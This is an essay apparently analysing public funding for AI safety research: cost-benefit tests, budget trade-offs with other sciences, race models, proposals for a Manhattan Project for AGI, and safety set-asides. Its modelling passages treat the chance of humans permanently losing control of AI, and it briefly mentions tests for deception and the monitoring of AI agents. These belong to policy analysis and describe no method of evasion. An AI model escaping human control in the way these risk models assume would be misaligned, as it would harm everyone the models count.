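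Neither calculation allows for spending that makes things worse. A reader of *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a 2025 forum post recommending Jones's paper, feared that $100 billion a year could do more harm than good, since many people who work on AI risk already accuse each other of increasing it. Suppose a $10 billion programme has a 70% chance of cutting the risk by 10 in a million and a 30% chance of raising it by 20 in a million. The programme would probably help, but its average effect is a cut of one in a million, which is too small to pass the test.

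It is also unclear what hundreds of billions of dollars would buy. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, pointed out that people knew what they were paying for in the pandemic, while most proposals for reducing AI risk would also change how companies develop AI. The economist Joshua Gans wrote in *I think we will be ok* that the only known method of reducing the risk was to slow AI down dramatically, and that this would not happen because AI is worth too much. If he is right, the main loss from pursuing safety would be the benefits of AI that people give up or wait longer for, which a research budget would not include.

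Some very large estimates assume that spending would make AI completely safe, so they don't show how much actual spending would be worth it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, found that a government acting in everyone's interest would give up at least 10% of consumption every year for complete safety, even if the risk from AI were near the bottom of the range that experts give. That is the most that people should be willing to pay for complete safety, which nobody is offering.

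The size of the danger is also disputed. Lashkari doubted that surveys of AI researchers measure it well, because the answers depend on how the questions are framed and people are bad at judging small probabilities. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that models like Jones's assume a superintelligence with the wrong goals would harm people and don't address whether it would have any reason to.

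The economist Judith Chevalier accepted Jones's view that society should invest significantly, but compared his value of life with the value implied by US spending on asteroid defence. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) estimated that about $3 billion of this spending had cut the chance of an impact devastating the country by 12 in a million over ten years. For a population of 340 million, that implies a value of only about $750,000 a life, a tenth of the figure Jones's model would suggest. In a 2023 survey, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not do this work.

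If $750,000 were the right value, a $10 billion AI programme would have to cut the risk by about 40 in a million. Chevalier did not conclude that it was. People may find very small risks hard to judge, and each country has a reason to let others pay for protection that covers the whole planet. Her comparison is therefore better evidence of what governments will spend than of what they should spend. It makes spending on the scale of Jones's tables seem politically unlikely.

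### Counting future people

Some arguments justify much larger sums by counting everyone who might ever live. Nick Bostrom estimated that the reachable universe could support at least 10⁵² human lives of ordinary length, mostly as minds running on computers. If each of those lives matters as much as one today, preventing extinction is worth more than almost anything else a government could do.

Shulman and Thornley, who are sympathetic to concern for the far future, said that this argument "overshoots" because it would justify extreme sacrifices by living people for minuscule reductions in risk. A government that followed it might cut pensions and medical care to build sealed underground colonies, or pay scientists large salaries to stop working on anything slightly dangerous, and voters would vote it out of office.

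A satirical appeal for money to build friendly AI before nanobots kill everyone takes this reasoning further. It assumes that the money has a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of saving 10⁵² future lives, which works out to an expected 10¹² (a trillion) lives saved. If a good charity can save a life for $3,000, this would justify spending $3 quadrillion on the project, roughly 25 years of the world's entire economic output. The same reasoning would justify an infinite budget if there were any chance that the number of future lives is infinite.

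The author then asks for $1 million a year, for ten or twenty years at most, based on a 10⁻⁴⁸ chance of saving 10⁵² lives. That chance amounts to an expected 10,000 lives saved, worth $30 million, which is more than the $20 million that twenty years of funding would cost.

The joke is based on a serious objection. Nobody could have evidence for a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, so people seeking funding can make up the figure, and the number of future lives is so large that almost any figure they choose will justify almost any budget. Advocates of a rival project can do the same. Yudkowsky called a similar problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, after the philosopher Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness makes it rational to believe in God.

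Defenders of expected value, the method of multiplying each outcome by its probability, usually reply that the method is sound but the inputs are bad. A project with a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of saving the future may have an equal chance of ruining it, in which case the two cancel out. This is a fair reply, but nobody has shown that the two chances are exactly equal. With 10⁵² lives at stake, a difference of 10⁻⁴¹ between them is worth 100 billion lives in expectation.

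Another reply is to ignore any probability below some cut-off. That stops the mugging, but the cut-off is arbitrary, and it can lead people to ignore a real danger if they divide it into risks small enough to fall below the cut-off. The economist Robin Hanson suggested instead that the more lives someone claims to control, the less likely the claim is to be true, because very few people can control that many lives. This has some appeal, but it could also lead people to dismiss good evidence that they live at an unusually important time.

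The test depends on how much a particular programme would reduce the danger from AI, and for a small grant that could be a very small number even if the danger is large. Many people who worry about AI say that the objection does not apply to them because they put the danger at 1% or 10%, far above 10⁻⁴⁰. They are right about the danger, but those figures don't measure how much a programme would reduce it.

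Counting only living people limits how much spending an invented probability can justify. With $3.3 quadrillion at stake, a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of saving everyone is worth far less than a cent. An advocate who wants $10 billion has to defend a probability of about three in a million, and others can examine the reasoning. Suppose the advocate thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will otherwise kill everyone, a 1% chance that the research will find a way to prevent it, and a 3% chance that companies will adopt the method in time. Multiplying these gives three in a million. All three estimates could be badly wrong, but each is about something people can investigate, such as how often companies have adopted safety methods before.

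Governments can still spend money on protecting future generations if living voters are willing to pay for it. Shulman and Thornley proposed that governments include this willingness to pay in the cost-benefit test, as American regulators have sometimes done for other moral concerns. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year to protect people not yet born, the government could spend up to $1.65 billion a year on things that do little for the present generation, such as refuges where a few survivors could start again.

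## What would the money be taken from?

A programme can be worth more than it costs and still be a poor choice, because the same money might do more good elsewhere. Critics of public funding for nanotechnology and AI have disagreed about who loses by it. Some worried about the poor and the sick, and others about taxpayers, other sciences, or people already harmed by today's AI. Some of these claims have much better evidence than others.

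### Winner's question to Congress

The political theorist Langdon Winner testified alongside Kurzweil and Peterson at the House science committee's hearing on 9 April 2003. He told the committee he wondered whether much of the research money would be "badly wasted in a time of great need" (Semiconductor Digest, 2003). The next day, he wrote that he was the only witness to question the case for nanotechnology compared with other national needs (Winner, 2003).

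In his written statement he posed three questions for anyone deciding which nanotechnology research to fund:

1. Should people keep trying to dominate nature? Winner's example was the Atlantic cod, which was disappearing because fishing boats had become so good at catching it.
2. Should the techniques that happen to be available decide what society aims for?
3. Is it wise to try out applications whose effects nobody could undo? He thought people should generally prefer technologies with reversible consequences.

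His complaint about the budget came from the question about techniques and aims. He thought a sensible government would decide what the country most needed and then look for research that might help. Nanotechnology's promoters had instead started with powerful tools and looked for uses that would attract money, such as drug delivery or weapons. The "grand challenges" that Lane and Kalil drew up to sell the initiative fit this description quite well. But basic research often works this way. For example, people called the first laser a solution looking for a problem.

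A bigger gap in Winner's argument was that he never said what Congress should fund instead. President Bush had asked for about $850 million for nanotechnology in 2004, less than 0.04% of federal spending. If Congress had refused, it would not have had to spend the money on hospitals or schools.

He proposed that Congress select small panels of ordinary citizens, much as courts select juries, to read documents, hear experts from several sides, and write reports with policy advice. He suggested that they first consider whether military nanotechnology would make people safer and whether industrial nanotechnology would create or eliminate jobs. He did not want to leave such questions to professional ethicists, who in his view rarely say "no". Representative Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, objected that the panels would give a forum to "the very nuts you are trying to overcome".

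Winner got part of what he wanted. The Act Bush signed that December named citizens' panels as one way to bring public views into the programme. But the panels had no power over the budget, so they could not make the comparison with other national needs that Winner had asked for.

### Can politicians choose research well?

In *Big Bucks for Small Technology*, the journalist Declan McCullagh opposed the same spending for a different reason. He thought private investors should pay for more of the research because politicians would misdirect public money. An agency can't judge a project by profit and loss as a company can, so he expected grants to go to fashionable subjects and people with connections.

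McCullagh had some evidence of this. Sherwood Boehlert, who chaired the science committee, had promised to do everything possible to bring a significant part of the research to New York, his home state. An industry group had made Newt Gingrich its chairman and charged companies up to $25,000 a year for benefits that included meeting legislators. McCullagh also doubted that governments could pick the right technology. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government programme in fast computing and AI, ended without meeting its goals. In the United States, Sematech, a consortium of 14 chipmakers, received about $800 million of public money over eight years, while its members earned about that much in profit every month.

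A Commerce Department official had predicted a $1 trillion market for nanotechnology products by 2015. McCullagh replied that a larger private reward weakens the case for a subsidy. The same reasoning now counts against public money for AI capability research, but it applies much less to safety research.

McCullagh's warning about incentives does apply to safety. He quoted a policy analyst who said that researchers have to "create a big problem" to get the government's attention, and that the money stops once they solve it. People who study AI catastrophes for a living do have a financial incentive to make them sound likely, which is a good reason to check their evidence but doesn't show that the danger isn't real. McCullagh's main example was climate research, and the world has continued to warm much as most climate scientists predicted.

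### Aaronson and the distant Singularity

Scott Aaronson was concerned with attention as well as money. In *The Singularity Is Far*, he gave five reasons for not spending his life worrying about the Singularity while war, poverty, disease and climate change still needed work. AI progress since 2008 has affected those reasons very differently.

| Aaronson's reason in 2008 | How it looks in late 2026 |
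|---|---|
| Researchers should first answer easier questions that the big one depends on | Companies built very capable AI without first explaining how intelligence works, but this is still good advice for choosing safety projects |
| People often discover that a distant goal was the wrong one | Weaker for AI, which is no longer distant, but unchanged for uploading minds |
| A few clever people already work on it, and there is little worth saying | Researchers can now test real systems, so there is far more to study |
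| The Doomsday Argument: if humanity has a vast future, people alive today are surprisingly early, so perhaps it doesn't | AI progress does not affect it, and it gives no reason to worry less about catastrophe |
| Human-level AI is probably "many more centuries or millennia" away | Progress has overtaken it |

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his own ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. He wrote that aircraft and atomic energy had still looked fifty years off when they were five years off. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson recalled telling Yudkowsky in 2009 that he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but was radically uncertain how long it would take. In 2022 Aaronson went to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

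Progress in AI has not made the older problems less serious. In 2008 Aaronson could say that a danger centuries away should wait. If the danger may be close, people have to compare what the next dollar would do for each problem, which is a much harder test for AI safety than the cost-benefit test. A $10 million safety programme passes the cost-benefit test if it cuts the chance of every American's death by about three in a billion. But a charity that saves a life for $3,000 could save about 3,300 people with the same money. To match that, the AI programme would have to cut the chance of everyone's death worldwide by about 400 in a billion. It might well do so, but an advocate has to defend a figure more than 100 times higher. Governments rarely spend spare money on the best available charity, though, so the comparison matters more to a donor than to Congress.

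### Does fear of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Speakers at the 2003 hearing also disagreed about which dangers the safety money should be spent on. Vicki Colvin, who ran a nanotechnology centre at Rice University, wanted research on how nanoparticles affect health and the environment. She thought self-replicating machines were too speculative to be a priority. Peterson agreed that research on the nearer dangers needed more money, but also wanted physicists to review whether molecular manufacturing was possible.

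Critics of the AI safety movement go further, claiming that talk of extinction draws attention away from biased decisions, false information and lost jobs. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee also warned that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

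*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds weak steps in one version of the claim, which holds that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, which then distracts people from present harms. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Even if the talk did attract investment, a critic would still have to show that the investment made people neglect present harms.

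*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five news items about AI as a threat to human existence, one read about its immediate harms, one read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times* so that all the items would be written in the same way.

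Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table gives the change in average ratings among people who read about existential threats, compared with the control group.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
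| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (just short of significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

"Significant" here means significant after correcting for the large number of hypotheses tested. The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which the larger third experiment did not reproduce. Whatever they had read, participants consistently thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. This is good evidence that a few alarming articles do not make people care less about present harms. It also fits the view in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that people who worry about one danger from AI are often more willing to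 worry about another.

A participant could raise one rating without lowering any other, but an agency with a fixed budget can't raise one grant without cutting something else. The participants also read five items in one sitting, while officials hear from lobbyists and advisers for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what they imply for funding and regulators' attention. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

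Britain made this kind of choice in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But the institute also took on work against fraud and child abuse images, which are present harms too, so the choice was not simply between present and future harms. The change also does not show that research on bias lost money elsewhere.

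### Has AI taken money from other sciences?

The president's 2026 budget request was the clearest attempt to favour AI over other research. It would have cut the National Science Foundation from about $9.1 billion to $3.9 billion while keeping its AI and quantum research at current levels. Congress rejected most of the cut and gave the foundation about $8.75 billion. Widder (2026) argued in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* that the foundation had lost its standing with the White House, but that the appropriations committees had continued to defend it.

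Other sciences still lost money. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, found that the foundation's research account was $7.18 billion in both 2024 and 2026, but funding for its technology directorate grew by 46%, from $618 million to $901 million. The six older research directorates together lost $860 million, or 16%. Social sciences fell by 40%, biology by 27%, geosciences by 22% and engineering by 17%. All six fell more than 5% below their 2024 levels, although Congress had said that none should.

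AI can account for only part of this displacement. The technology directorate supports many fields besides AI, and by law 41% of its 2025 budget went to small businesses. Its growth accounts for only about a third of what the older directorates lost. Those older directorates include the computing directorate, which has long funded much of the foundation's AI research.

The foundation also withheld money that Congress had provided. Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that put the amount at $1.4 billion over a year, about a fifth of the foundation's main research budget. AIP's *The Week of Oct 5, 2026* (2026) gave the unspent amount as $1 billion. The quoted *Times* passage does not say that AI received the money, despite the word "diverted" in Political Wire's title. Political decisions to cut grants are a more likely cause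 of at least some of the losses than a shift of money to AI. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) reported that DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting group, had initiated terminations and that the White House had also chosen awards to cut.

McKenzie (2026) reports in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* that, for 2027, House appropriators backed cuts of 20% to the foundation and 17% to NASA's science programmes, while Senate appropriators proposed modest increases for both. The two chambers had not settled the difference, and temporary funding was due to run out on 11 December.

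The $5 billion that the White House promised in July for AI in science looks more like a direct transfer. Kovac reported that it would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies. Unless those agencies receive extra money, they will have to cut other work. Some of the cuts may fall on ordinary biology or physics, though researchers in those fields may get part of the money back.

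Britain shows a similar pattern, and the cause is just as hard to tell. In early 2026 its main research funder announced £1.6 billion for AI over four years, while particle physicists and astronomers faced cuts of around 30%. The council that funds those two fields blamed rising costs, including energy and international subscriptions. If that is right, the council would have needed savings even without the AI programme.

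In all these cases, the AI funding was mainly for building or using AI. The cases support a complaint about AI's growing share of science budgets, but they do not show that safety research took money from other fields.

### Taxes, small budgets and shared benefits

Goertzel wanted to pay for his programme by taxing wealthy companies and people, so that existing research would lose nothing. A tax moves the cost from other programmes to taxpayers, who would also have had uses for the money. Jones has raised the possibility of taxing GPUs, the chips that most AI runs on, to pay for safety research. Such a tax would fall mostly on the companies that create the risk and on their customers, which seems fairer than cutting funding for biology. But it would make computing more expensive for universities unless the law exempted them.

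Advocates can also reply that safety budgets are tiny. The $10 million that Congress gave the federal AI testing centre for 2026 is about what the National Science Foundation's research account provides every 12 hours, and doubling it would barely affect another science. This reply does not work for the much larger sums in Jones's calculations, because $100 billion a year is more than half of what the president requested for all federal research and development in 2026. There are also few experienced safety researchers, so even a small new agency would have to hire some of them away from other safety work.

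*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) includes a more ambitious reply: a safe superintelligence could help solve every other existential threat, so money spent on AI safety indirectly helps with all of them. That would be a reason to move almost any research budget into AI, and it holds only if the safety research succeeds. Shared benefits are easier to defend when they don't depend on a superintelligence. Better tests for deception would help catch AI systems that mislead customers today, and most of Shulman and Thornley's package would protect people from natural pandemics as well as engineered ones.

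### Customers or capability research?

A government can also get more safety research without spending much of its own money, by requiring AI companies to devote more of their computing power to it. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, asked where that computing power should come from. Gan modelled a company that initially uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers.

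The model covers an 18-month period that begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top experts. It assumes a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI during this period if the company goes at full speed. Gan took that figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A regulator tries to reduce the risk without delaying any advance in capability by more than 12 months. The regulator also limits how much service customers lose, in the main case to 11.5% of what they would have received during the 18 months.

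If customers give up the computing power, better models still arrive on time, but people get less use out of the current ones. If capability researchers give it up, progress slows. Safety researchers then have longer to prepare for each advance, but people are also exposed to the dangers of each stage for longer, and customers wait longer for better models. On balance, taking computing power from capability research cuts the risk by about 25% more than taking the same amount from customers.

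The better source of extra computing power for safety depends on whether customers can use the computing power freed when the period ends and the company no longer needs capability research. If they can use it immediately, each month of delay deprives them of a lot, so it is better to take the extra safety computing from them at the start. If they can't, delay deprives them of little, and some of the safety computing should come from capability research too. The break-even point is when customers can use 63.5% of the company's computing power after the period ends.

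The table shows the lowest risk that Gan found as customers give up more service. The company can change its allocation at twelve stages.

| Service customers lose | Risk if only customers give up computing power | Risk if research can give it up too, and customers can use what it later frees | Risk if research can give it up too, but customers can't use what it later frees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
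| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

At the lowest level of sacrifice, timing matters more than whether capability research gives up any computing power, which hardly matters. With a constant allocation, taking computing power only from customers cuts the risk to 57.7%, but doing more of the safety research early cuts it to 51%, because early discoveries reduce the danger at every later stage. When customers give up more, taking computing power from capability research becomes much more valuable, because each further loss of service hurts customers more than the last.

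These risk figures depend on the model's assumptions. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. He also assumed that the danger ends with the 18-month period. In a version where it continues, one of his constant allocations leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe. The model has only one company and represents its rivals by the limit on delay. But the break-even point stays the same if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, so a regulator could use it without settling how dangerous AI is.

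The break-even point depends on how much computing power already goes to capability research. Above about 64%, Gan's model favours slowing capability research over rationing customers, even if customers could use all the computing power this frees. Anthropic's financial statements imply that at least 73% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, up from at least 62% in 2025. These figures include free users and the company's own use of its models, so the share for capability research alone may be below 64%. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, so moving 1% of that to safety would provide about $56 million in three months, more than five times the federal testing centre's annual budget.

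## Would public money make AI safer or only faster?

Public money adds to total spending on AI, whereas moving computing power within a company does not. Even money meant for safety may bring powerful systems sooner and leave less time to prepare for them, and other countries may respond by spending more. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing it safely, so the least careful competitor may win. It also warns that a race would encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

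### A model of the race

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, set out a simple mathematical version. Two teams decide how much to spend on research. The winner gets the whole prize, and the loser gets nothing back. Team *i*'s chance of building AGI is

*p*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ × *x*ᵢ / (*b*ᵢ + *x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the team's spending, *x*ⱼ is its rival's, *a*ᵢ is the best chance its technology could give it, and *b*ᵢ measures how hard the research is. Each team cares more about winning than about profit, so it spends as much as it can without expecting a loss.

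Suppose the prize is worth $100 billion and *b* is $10 billion for both teams. Team A's best possible chance of winning is 50% and Team B's is 40%. Team A will spend $40 billion for a 40% chance of winning, which just breaks even. Team B would spend $30 billion if it were alone, but it stays out because, once Team A has committed $40 billion, Team B's first dollar would return only 80 cents on average.

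Adding more weak teams changes nothing, because they stay out too. Adding teams as strong as Team A doesn't raise total spending, since they would share the same $40 billion. Naudé and Dimitri therefore expected few serious competitors, perhaps half a dozen. But the result depends on Team A's goal. If Team A maximizes profit, it spends only $8 billion and Team B enters with $22 billion, so there are more competitors but less research.

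A government can change the race in several ways. The table applies each policy to Team A in the original example.

| Policy | Team A's research spending | Chance that it builds AGI |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40 billion | 40% |
| Government pays half the research costs | $90 billion, half of it public | 45% |
| A second prize of $20 billion for a lesser result, with a best possible chance of 50% | $50 billion | 42% |
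| A 50% tax on the main prize | $15 billion | 30% |
| An 80% tax on the main prize | Nothing | 0% |

The subsidy speeds up the race, as critics fear, though $45 billion of public money raises the chance of AGI by only five percentage points. A second prize also speeds up the race, because a team that might win something for a partial success can afford to spend more. (The formula in Naudé and Dimitri's working paper would give 50% here instead of 42%, because it treats the value of the second prize as an extra chance of winning the first.) Naudé and Dimitri recommended second prizes anyway because they thought higher spending would improve the quality of the research, but they accepted that this would make public control more urgent.

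The proposed tax would vary with how friendly the AGI was, from nothing for the friendliest to 100% for the most dangerous. This could change which teams compete. If Team A's design faced a 50% tax and Team B's faced none, Team A would spend at most $15 billion, while Team B would enter with $30 billion and keep Team A out. But the tax authority would have to measure friendliness in advance, since it could not collect anything after a catastrophe. Companies could also move to a country without the tax.

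Public procurement, in which the government orders the AI it wants, gives officials more say over the design. Naudé and Dimitri suggested that contracts could limit a system's autonomy, require developers to test the system in a virtual world first, and make competing teams work together. They admitted that a government-led coalition to build AGI would amount to nationalising it.

The main weakness of Naudé and Dimitri's model is that teams never choose how careful to be. Naudé and Dimitri took the link between racing and danger from a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which a team's score is its ability minus its safety precautions. A team with ability 0.6 and precautions of 0.5 scores 0.1, and loses to a team with ability 0.4 and no precautions. In the 2016 model, adding teams increases the danger. Naudé and Dimitri's equations don't show that a better-funded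 team would spend any of the money on safety.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also found that more competitors make each company race harder, at least if adding companies does not by itself increase the industry's total danger. Each company gains from arriving first but counts only its own share of the damage a catastrophe would do to the industry. In Gan's main example, three racing companies get from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts in 18 months. A shared limit on computing power for capability research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. The 75% comes from the same forecasters' example used in Gan's study of computing power, so the comparison matters more than either figure.

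Some experimental evidence suggests that competition makes people careless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a risk borne only by the person who chose it, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A taste for risk did not fully explain the unsafe choices, as early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind also contributed. Heads of government have advisers and far more to lose, so the experiment is weak evidence of how strong the effect would be between countries.

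### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, asked for something close to the subsidy in the table. The top recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission also wanted multi-year contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the project's supplies, which would put its orders ahead of other customers'. All 12 commissioners approved the report. The recommendation named no sum and contained no safety requirement. It defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence.

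The commissioners argued that whichever country leads in such technologies will gain lasting military and economic power. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the United States should assume China could surprise it at any time, and should not wait for intelligence agencies to report that China was ahead. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, worried more about complacency than about a lack of regulation. Asked about losing control of AGI, Kuiken said he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government, though he accepted that there were risks to confront along the way.

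That reply deals with who should own a machine that people can control, but gives no reason to think a democracy would find the machine easier to control. The argument about surprise is also too flexible, because it would justify racing whatever the evidence about China showed. The USCC's own report found that the United States was ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models, though it also said China was advancing quickly. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, called the evidence for the proposal "threadbare".

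How much danger a country should accept to win an AI race depends on how bad losing would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, gives a safe winner a payoff of 1 and a safe loser 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Suppose racing raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 70%, its rival doesn't respond, and a catastrophe gives everyone a payoff of 0. If the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), racing is worthwhile as long as it adds less than about a 29% chance of catastrophe. If a safe loser gets 70% of what the winner gets (*W* = 0.3), the limit falls to about 7%. People who describe AGI as a prize that only one country can enjoy are therefore also arguing, even if unintentionally, for taking much larger risks to get it.

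Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, also wanted a national programme, but one modelled on the Apollo moon landings. Matt Chessen is a former American diplomat, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They thought a secret military project would make the public distrust AI, concentrate power, and provoke a race that China might win because it builds power stations much faster. Their open, civilian programme would help schools and small businesses use AI, pay for technical approaches that companies neglect, and invest heavily in safety and security research.

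An open programme would make it easier for outsiders to spot dangerous work, and other countries might find it less threatening. But Chessen and Martell also asked for more energy, a national store of training data and new routes to AGI, all of which would speed up capability research, and they did not say what share of the funding would go to safety. The original Apollo programme was a race against the Soviet Union. Kuiken had cited it, alongside the Manhattan Project, as an example of what he wanted because the government had run both through contracts with industry.

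The AI researcher Kristinn Thórisson thought the idea absurd. In *Laughable Madness*, he argued that the Manhattan Project had rested on well-tested physics, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence, and he compared an AGI project to paying medieval alchemists to make gold. That objection now looks weak, because companies have since built AI that does a great deal of expert work without such a theory. I think his other warning has held up better, that a large American project would draw other nations into a contest for AI weapons whether or not it ever produced AGI.

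Chessen and Martell estimated that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost about 0.4% of GDP a year, equivalent to $100 billion today. A project of that size would add roughly a seventh to what the four largest technology companies planned to invest in 2026. It might therefore speed up AI development only modestly, while doing much more to convince other governments that they were in a race. Money may not have been the main obstacle, either. ThePrint reported that Commissioner Jacob Helberg suggested faster permits for data centres. It also noted that OpenAI, a likely recipient of contracts, had asked for more government funding of AI.

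### What the government did instead

By late 2026, the White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, said that America was in a race and intended to win it. But the site's flagship programme, the Genesis Mission, uses AI to speed up research in other sciences. Launched in November 2025, it brings together 15 federal agencies, companies, universities and the Department of Energy's national laboratories, some of which began in the Manhattan Project.

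*White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that the $5 billion promised in July for AI in science is for Genesis and covers 278 projects. That averages about $18 million each, which suits many separate research teams better than one attempt to build AGI. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports another $159 million in project awards in October. Genesis may still make AI more capable indirectly, for example by producing better chips or new scientific data for training.

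The government has also helped companies build faster by speeding up federal permits for data centres. On safety, it has relied mainly on agreements with them. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The accord that six companies signed in September commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan pointed out that it has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In his model, the audits can reduce danger but don't slow the companies down.

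In October, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). In its 2025 report, the commission urged Congress to fund a quantum technology initiative (Breaking Defense, *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China*, 2025).

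### Reserving a share for safety

A government could require that some of its AI funding go to safety. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and colleagues made the best-known proposal of this kind in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), which called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A third of the president's $2.8 billion AI research request for 2026 would be about $930 million, or 93 times what Congress gave the federal testing centre.

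With a fixed share, safety funding grows automatically with capability funding. Officials don't have to work out the right amount each year, and safety researchers don't have to compete for every grant with people who can promise a better product. But the benefit depends on what counts as safety work. "Safety and ethical use" could cover tests for deception, studies of biased hiring software and ordinary debugging. An agency could reach a third by relabelling work it already funds, much as some agencies did with nanotechnology. Even small shares are hard to win. A 5% set-aside proposed for the nanotechnology programme in 2003 failed.

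Voluntary pledges to set aside a share of resources for safety are even weaker. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and *Fortune* reported that the team never received the promised share.

In Gan's model, if companies keep racing, raising the share of every company's computing power reserved for safety from 5% to 25% cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. If capability research stays at 50%, safety makes up a third of all research, as Bengio and colleagues wanted. The effect is limited because Gan assumed diminishing returns from safety research, so five times the computing power produces safety knowledge only about 62% faster. The common speed rule instead leaves the safety share at 5% and gives researchers almost four times as long.

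Nobody has measured how quickly returns to safety research diminish, and Gan's coordinated pace doesn't account for what the public loses by waiting for better AI. Still, a cut of 21 percentage points would be enormous if real. The model supports reserving a share for safety, but also suggests that a government should not expect that share to make up for a faster race.

### Safety work that makes AI more capable

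Money reserved for safety can also end up helping capability research, most directly when a company uses it to replace its own safety spending. Suppose a company plans to spend $50 million on safety and receives a public grant of $20 million for the same work. If it then cuts its own safety spending to $35 million, total safety spending rises by only $5 million, and the company has $15 million more to spend on capability research. A government can reduce this problem by funding universities and independent laboratories, or by requiring companies to maintain their own safety spending.

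The results of safety research can also be used to make AI more capable, as happened when training on human feedback helped turn text generators into popular chatbots. The same is true of research on how abilities emerge as models grow, the area that ranked first in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues. Forecasting a dangerous ability helps people prepare for it, but a company could use the same forecast to decide which model to train next. One respondent feared that such gains in capability would cancel out the safety benefit, and suggested supporting independent researchers and academic laboratories. Respondents who favoured monitoring AI agents worried that the same tools could help with surveillance of people, so they wanted funders to support monitoring outside direct government control.

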